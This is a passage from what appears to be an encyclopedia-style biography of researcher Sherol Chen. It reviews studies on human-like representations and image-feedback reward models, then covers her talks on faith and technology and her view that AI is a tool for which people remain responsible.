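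The reviewed evidence was mixed. Vision models that recognised objects better often matched human similarity judgments less well. In another study, models with very high or very low alignment learned better from a few examples than those in between.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the additional training that makes language models better at following instructions also brings their representations closer to people's. This alignment therefore tends to accompany a behaviour that users value. However, the same training could be producing both, so the result does not show that increasing alignment would make a model follow instructions better. Larger models also matched people better, with a correlation of 0.54 between alignment and the length of a model's embeddings.

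### User intent and feedback on images

Two 2024 papers address user intent more directly, and both rely on people's judgments of images instead of comparing internal representations. Chen was second of ten authors on the earlier one, *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*. In it, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied whether people rate an AI-generated image differently when they have a use for it in mind, treating the intended use as a stand-in for the user's intent.

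Nine annotators rated four images for each of 1,338 prompts on a scale from 1 to 4. Three annotators judged each image as a T-shirt graphic, three as a presentation visual and three as a phone background. One image of a hedgehog averaged 3.33 as a T-shirt graphic but 2 as a phone background.

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement among people judging for the same use was 0.447 for T-shirts, 0.436 for presentations and 0.347 for phone backgrounds. Between people judging for different uses, it was 0.458 for presentations and T-shirts, 0.302 for phone backgrounds and presentations, and 0.293 for T-shirts and phone backgrounds.

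These figures show clearly that people disagree about images, but they are weaker evidence that the intended use causes the disagreement. Different people rated each image for each use, so the effect of purpose can't be separated from differences in taste. Both of the low figures between uses also involve phone backgrounds, on which annotators agreed least to begin with.

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the same ratings in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, a study of how to teach a model what people like. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score an output, and use its scores to improve the generator. People can give coarse feedback, such as a thumbs up or one overall rating, or fine-grained feedback on separate qualities. The study found that fine-grained feedback often did not produce a better reward model than coarse feedback. Chen was seventh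 of 18 authors.

The coarse feedback in the experiments was the average of each image's nine ratings from 1 to 4, across all three uses, rather than the thumbs up or down in the paper's title. For the fine-grained feedback, AI models rather than people scored each image on 12 attributes. Eight concerned the image itself, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny. The other four concerned how well it matched the objects, actions, descriptions and relations in the prompt. For "a black apple and a green backpack", software would generate questions such as what colour the backpack was, and check the answers against the image.

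The coarse reward model predicted the overall rating directly from the image and prompt. The fine-grained model first predicted the attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum to predict the overall rating.

In the first experiment, on about 5,000 images, the coarse model predicted people's ratings of new images better. It was also cheaper for a given level of accuracy, on the assumption that every label costs the same. The researchers then had each reward model pick its favourites from newly generated images and asked people to compare the choices. The coarse model's advantage almost disappeared:

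| Basis of comparison | Preferred coarse model's choice | Preferred fine-grained model's choice | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 25.6% | 24.9% | 49.5% |
| Distorted | 36.9% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| Captivating | 18.4% | 19.1% | 62.5% |
| Funny | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The eight detailed questions about image quality also took longer, at about 186 seconds in total, compared with an average of 52.7 seconds for an overall comparison. Many of the answers provided little information, since people were unsure more than half the time for most of the attributes.

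Collins and colleagues offered several explanations for the poor result. The AI-supplied scores may not have matched what people would have said, the weighted sum may have been too simple, or averaging ratings made for different uses may have hidden real preferences. The last explanation is relevant to Chen's interest in user intent, because averaging discards the information about purpose that the earlier study had collected.

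In the second experiment, the researchers removed the uncertainty about what people cared about by inventing a rule that labelled an image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model trained on those three attributes did better than the coarse model. Adding the other image attributes helped little, and training only on the wrong attributes sharply reduced performance.

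This shows that detailed feedback can help when the developer knows which details matter. But the invented rule used the same AI-supplied scores that the model learned from, so the test was much easier than predicting a person's taste. Collins and colleagues left open how to find the right attributes, which may vary by person and use.

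## Public speaking and organising on faith and AI

While doing this research on how a model can learn what a user wants, Chen also gave talks on faith and technology, in which she discusses what people should want from AI. Most of the evidence about these talks comes from her own list of talks, speaker biographies and the web pages of Christian organisations, though journalists also wrote about her in 2021 and 2023.

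### Passion Talks

The earliest of these activities is Passion Talks, a series of conferences where Christian academics and professionals give short talks about how their faith relates to their work. According to the biography for her 2020 appearance on allthingsnew.tech, Chen is the "founder and CEO of Passion Talks International".

InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, the campus ministry whose graduate groups ran the early conferences, gives a different account. Honeycutt, in *What are Passion Talks and How Do They Work?*, credits the idea to Christian graduate students who met each year at a winter conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were frustrated that there was no room for their intellectual lives at church events or for their faith at academic conferences. They held the first conference at Stanford in August 2013, with 16 speakers and an audience of 50 to 60. By 2015 it had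 24 speakers and about 110 registrations. The topics included natural theology, biological determinism and a talk on failing to get tenure.

Honeycutt's *Passion Talks (Highlighting Community)* (2015) adds that graduate fellowships at Stanford and Berkeley convened that year's event and some speakers came from UC Santa Cruz and Google. Neither account names Chen. As a Santa Cruz doctoral student, she could have helped start the series, or she could have founded a separate organisation that grew out of it. According to InterVarsity, groups in other countries had taken up the format by 2016, which would explain the word "International". According to the biography, Chen has also encouraged "faith-driven excellence and academic curiosity for over a decade". That period, counted back from May 2020, starts at least three years before the Stanford conference, so it probably covers more than Passion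 Talks.

The 2022 theme of the Passion Talks series was "Shaping Spaces", with a special call for talks on mental health and addiction. Chen's list of talks includes instructions for a prayer exercise at the 2023 workshop. Participants chose five of their own projects, prayed about each and wrote down what came to them. They then sketched one project as a poster with pen and paper and gathered feedback on it.

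### Talks and faith groups at Google

Chen presents that list in *Intellectual Generosity*, alongside her ideas about learning and faith. It begins in 2018, when she spoke at a church, a Christian high school, the Bethel School of Technology and the Silicon Valley Prayer Breakfast, among other places. The breakfast later became Connect Silicon Valley, where she lists further talks in 2021 and 2023. Guideposts' *Silicon Valley Breakfast Event Brings Faith and Business Together* reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the event's 25th annual gathering.

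In 2019 Chen took part in a panel on AI for the Lausanne Movement, an international network of evangelical Christians. She lists no location for the panel, but it was probably part of the movement's Global Workplace Forum, held in Manila that year.

Chen also says her role in Google's Inter Belief Network, which brings together the company's employee faith groups, began in 2019. Christianity Today (2020) compared such groups to sanctioned clubs, where people discuss company culture, holidays and religious accommodation, and can find mentors. Google's network has Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and interfaith chapters, according to the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *Google's Inter Belief Network (IBN)*. It aims to support employees and to bring the views of religious communities into Google's products. Religion Watch's *Spirituality and religion at work aims for more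 diversity and voice* reported that the network had 10,000 members worldwide.

The 2020 podcast biography describes Chen as a founding member of the network and a member of the first steering committee of the Google Christian Fellowship. On her page *Arts, Education, & Society*, she calls herself a "Founding Advisor" of the network since 2019. Founding member and founding advisor may be the same role. The Religious Freedom & Business Foundation refers to several founders and names one, Naomi Kraus, which is consistent with Chen being another, but the specific titles rest on her own descriptions. She also lists herself as an adviser since 2020 to the Faith and Work Movement, which runs calls for leaders of Christian workplace groups.

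The Manila forum led to an online event in April 2020. According to the Lausanne Movement's *Global Prayer for Tech* (2020), Christian leaders from Google, Facebook and other technology companies organised a Global Day of Prayer for Tech, which began on the evening of 24 April and ran for 24 hours. The organisers saw a divide between technology and Christian ministry, and wanted churches around the world to pray for the people in charge of influential technologies. The announcement doesn't name Chen.

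Two weeks later, allthingsnew.tech released the podcast episode with Chen, who was then working on game characters at Stadia. She and the host, Paul Taylor, discussed how making a game resembles the biblical story of creation, the difficulties Christians face in gaming, and why stories are powerful. The title, *Creative and Created in God's Image*, refers to a common Christian argument that if God made people in his own image, making things is part of their purpose.

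In July 2021, *The New York Times* published Linda Kinstler's essay *Can Silicon Valley Find God?*, about efforts to bring religious thought into the technology industry. Kinstler wrote about meetings that Chen held for colleagues and about "Pray for Tech" sessions. These sessions may be linked to the 2020 day of prayer, whose website used the same name.

Chen's list for 2021 also includes a talk, "Exploring Faith", in a Google Research series. In 2022 she gave "AI and the Stories We Tell Ourselves" for the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science. Most of her public statements about AI and faith date from 2023, when chatbots had made the subject popular. The latest entry on her list is an April 2024 panel on faith, work and the war in Ukraine, and there are none from 2025 or 2026.

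Interest in the subject has grown since then. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* describes six-week courses on how Christians should engage with AI, a "Christians in Tech" social event in San Francisco, and a summit on God and AI held by the AI company Anthropic.

### Chen's views on AI

Chen starts from the biblical commandment to love God with all one's heart, soul, mind and strength. She takes loving with the mind to mean making the effort to understand, because "it's hard to fully love the things we don't understand". In her view, loving a neighbour therefore includes "paying the cost of understanding" that person. Chen calls this approach intellectual generosity. She often presents it to Christian audiences but writes that she doesn't mean it to be exclusive to any faith.

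She applied the idea to AI in 2023 as the main speaker at Azusa Pacific University, a Christian university in California. Much of the talk was a history of the field. Chen told the audience that AI dates from the 1950s and that plenty of accessible research and teaching material exists. Foster reported that Chen connected this with James 1:5, which tells anyone who lacks wisdom to ask God for it. In Chen's view, greater understanding strengthens faith, and faith opens people to the wisdom they need to ignore the "noise" around AI.

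Chen then turned to the people who build AI. Citing Romans 8:19, she said that God calls people to create "with hope and humility". In her view, they are responsible for what they make and how they make it, so they must understand their tools and the effects on their neighbours. Hope seems to refer to her belief that people can and should use AI for good despite fears of misuse, and humility to the need to learn about consequences before assuming they will be good.

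The biblical support is looser than the practical argument. Romans 8:19 describes creation waiting for the children of God to be revealed, and Foster's report does not include the reasoning from that verse to a duty to create. The practical argument does not depend on a particular verse, since anyone who accepts responsibility for a product has a reason to find out what it does. But it gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to build a feature known to help most users and harm a few. Chen's remarks contain no rule for weighing the benefit against the harm, and no account of when an engineer should refuse to build something.

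People often ask Chen how they should use AI. In the description of a 2023 talk for 1Flourish Capital and Connect Silicon Valley, she answers that it depends on "the type of people we want to be", and that this choice of character should guide the use of tools, "not the other way around". By this reasoning, a student who has decided to become a patient, careful writer should reject a program that finishes every sentence, however convenient it is. In another 2023 talk, at The Gathering, Chen observed that AI was leading people to reconsider what it means to be human. She thought faith and ethics should concentrate on what people should want from themselves, and her own answer included staying curious.

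Others in the same debate have argued that AI also influences the people who use it. In Christianity Today's *AI Will Shape Your Soul* (2023), Paul Taylor, a pastor in Palo Alto and former product manager at Oracle, said that talking to a chatbot trains a person in a certain kind of interaction, even with nobody at the other end. Gretchen Huizinga, a podcast host at Microsoft Research, thought people would come to treat one another as they treat machines. If they are right, people's character is partly a result of the tools they already use. This doesn't refute Chen, who was describing how people ought to choose, but it makes her advice harder to follow, because people would have to keep checking whether a tool had changed what they wanted. Her principle is also easiest for an individual to apply. A company or a country contains people with different ideals, and she does not explain whose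 should prevail.

Chen's best-known statement on the subject comes from the same article, where she said that AI "doesn't achieve anything intrinsically" because it is a tool. She added, "We ought not to reassign our callings and responsibilities to the tools we invent." In Christian usage, a calling is work that God wants a person to do. Her reasoning appears to be that a tool has no purposes of its own, so the people using it give its work a purpose and remain responsible for the result. Chen's list of talks reproduces the passage along with the article writer's own lines that follow it, including one about not outsourcing love of neighbour to robots. Chen presumably agrees with those lines.

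It is hard to decide when help with a task becomes a transfer of responsibility. The article mentions pastors who use AI to find illustrations for sermons and to write newsletter copy about church picnics. A sermon is closer to the centre of a pastor's calling than a newsletter is. Chen's words are compatible with letting AI do only the routine parts, but also with the much looser rule that it may draft anything so long as a person checks the result and takes the blame for mistakes. Kenneth Arnold, a computer scientist at Calvin University, offered a more concrete answer for writing. He was building an assistant that puts questions and suggestions in the margin and leaves the sentences to the writer. Chen and her co-authors raised a similar concern in their research, warning that writers might let a language model do their thinking.

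After Chen's talk at the Azusa Pacific conference, Louise Ko Huang, who directs the university's Center for Research in Science, had the audience walk to different corners of the room to show how much they agreed with a series of statements. Almost everyone strongly agreed that ethical norms should apply to AI. They split fairly evenly on whether people can claim credit for AI authorship, whether AI can influence ministry and ideas about God, and whether it can destroy humanity.

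Four members of the university's faculty and staff then discussed the same questions. Alex Yu, the director of data analytics, regarded ChatGPT as just another tool for completing a project. Karen Lang, who led the writing programme's instruction, strongly disagreed. She said teaching should aim to produce better writers rather than better papers, and that students should have something of their own to say. Mihretu Guta, a philosopher, took a similar view, calling ChatGPT a mental crutch that teaches people to depend on it. Foster does not report any opinion on authorship from the fourth panellist, Mike Truong, or from Chen.

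Yu and Lang were partly talking about different kinds of work. The method may matter little when the goal is a finished report, but a student essay exists largely to make the student practise thinking. Chen's statement about tools could support either of them. Yu could agree that AI is a tool and take responsibility for the finished project, while Lang could reply that students must not hand over the responsibility of learning to write. The panellists did agree that AI could benefit ministry, and that it could not destroy humanity because only people could do that. The second point resembles Chen's view that a tool achieves nothing by itself.

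### AI and Faith

Some descriptions of Chen call her a contributor to AI and Faith, an interfaith organisation founded in 2017 by the lawyer David Brenner. Brenner told Christianity Today that technology companies were discussing free will, human distinctiveness and the meaning of life without any deep moral or spiritual foundation. He thought religious communities had long experience with these questions. The group recruits experts in technology, theology, ethics and business, and by August 2026 AI and Faith's *Our Experts* listed 223. They include a Catholic priest who has advised the Vatican, the founder of a Muslim advocacy network and a co-founder of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. The group has also filed a brief with a White House working group on AI, arguing for values such as reliability and impartiality.

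Sherol Chen does not appear in AI and Faith's lists of experts from March or August 2026, where the only Chen is Phil Chen, a venture capitalist. She also doesn't mention the group among the community roles on her own page. "Contributor" could easily be mistaken for a formal title there, because AI and Faith has contributing fellows, who edit its publications, organise programmes and build contacts with other groups. It also has research fellows, who study religious perspectives on AI, and advisers, who offer expertise and speak at events.

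Press coverage gives no firmer support. Christianity Today identified Brenner and Huizinga by their positions at AI and Faith but called Chen only a research engineer at a big technology company. This is weak evidence that she held no position there, because the article also introduced Arnold without mentioning the group, and he is now one of its advisers, though he may have joined after the article appeared.

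The description may come from Kinstler's essay, which covers both Chen and AI and Faith but does not call her a member. In a notice about the essay, AI and Faith (2021) wrote that more than half a dozen of its founding experts and "related partners" appeared in it. The notice names only Brenner, so a reader could have assumed that Chen was one of the others. Chen may have helped the group informally or held a role before 2026, but the documented connection is that she and AI and Faith appeared in the same two articles.
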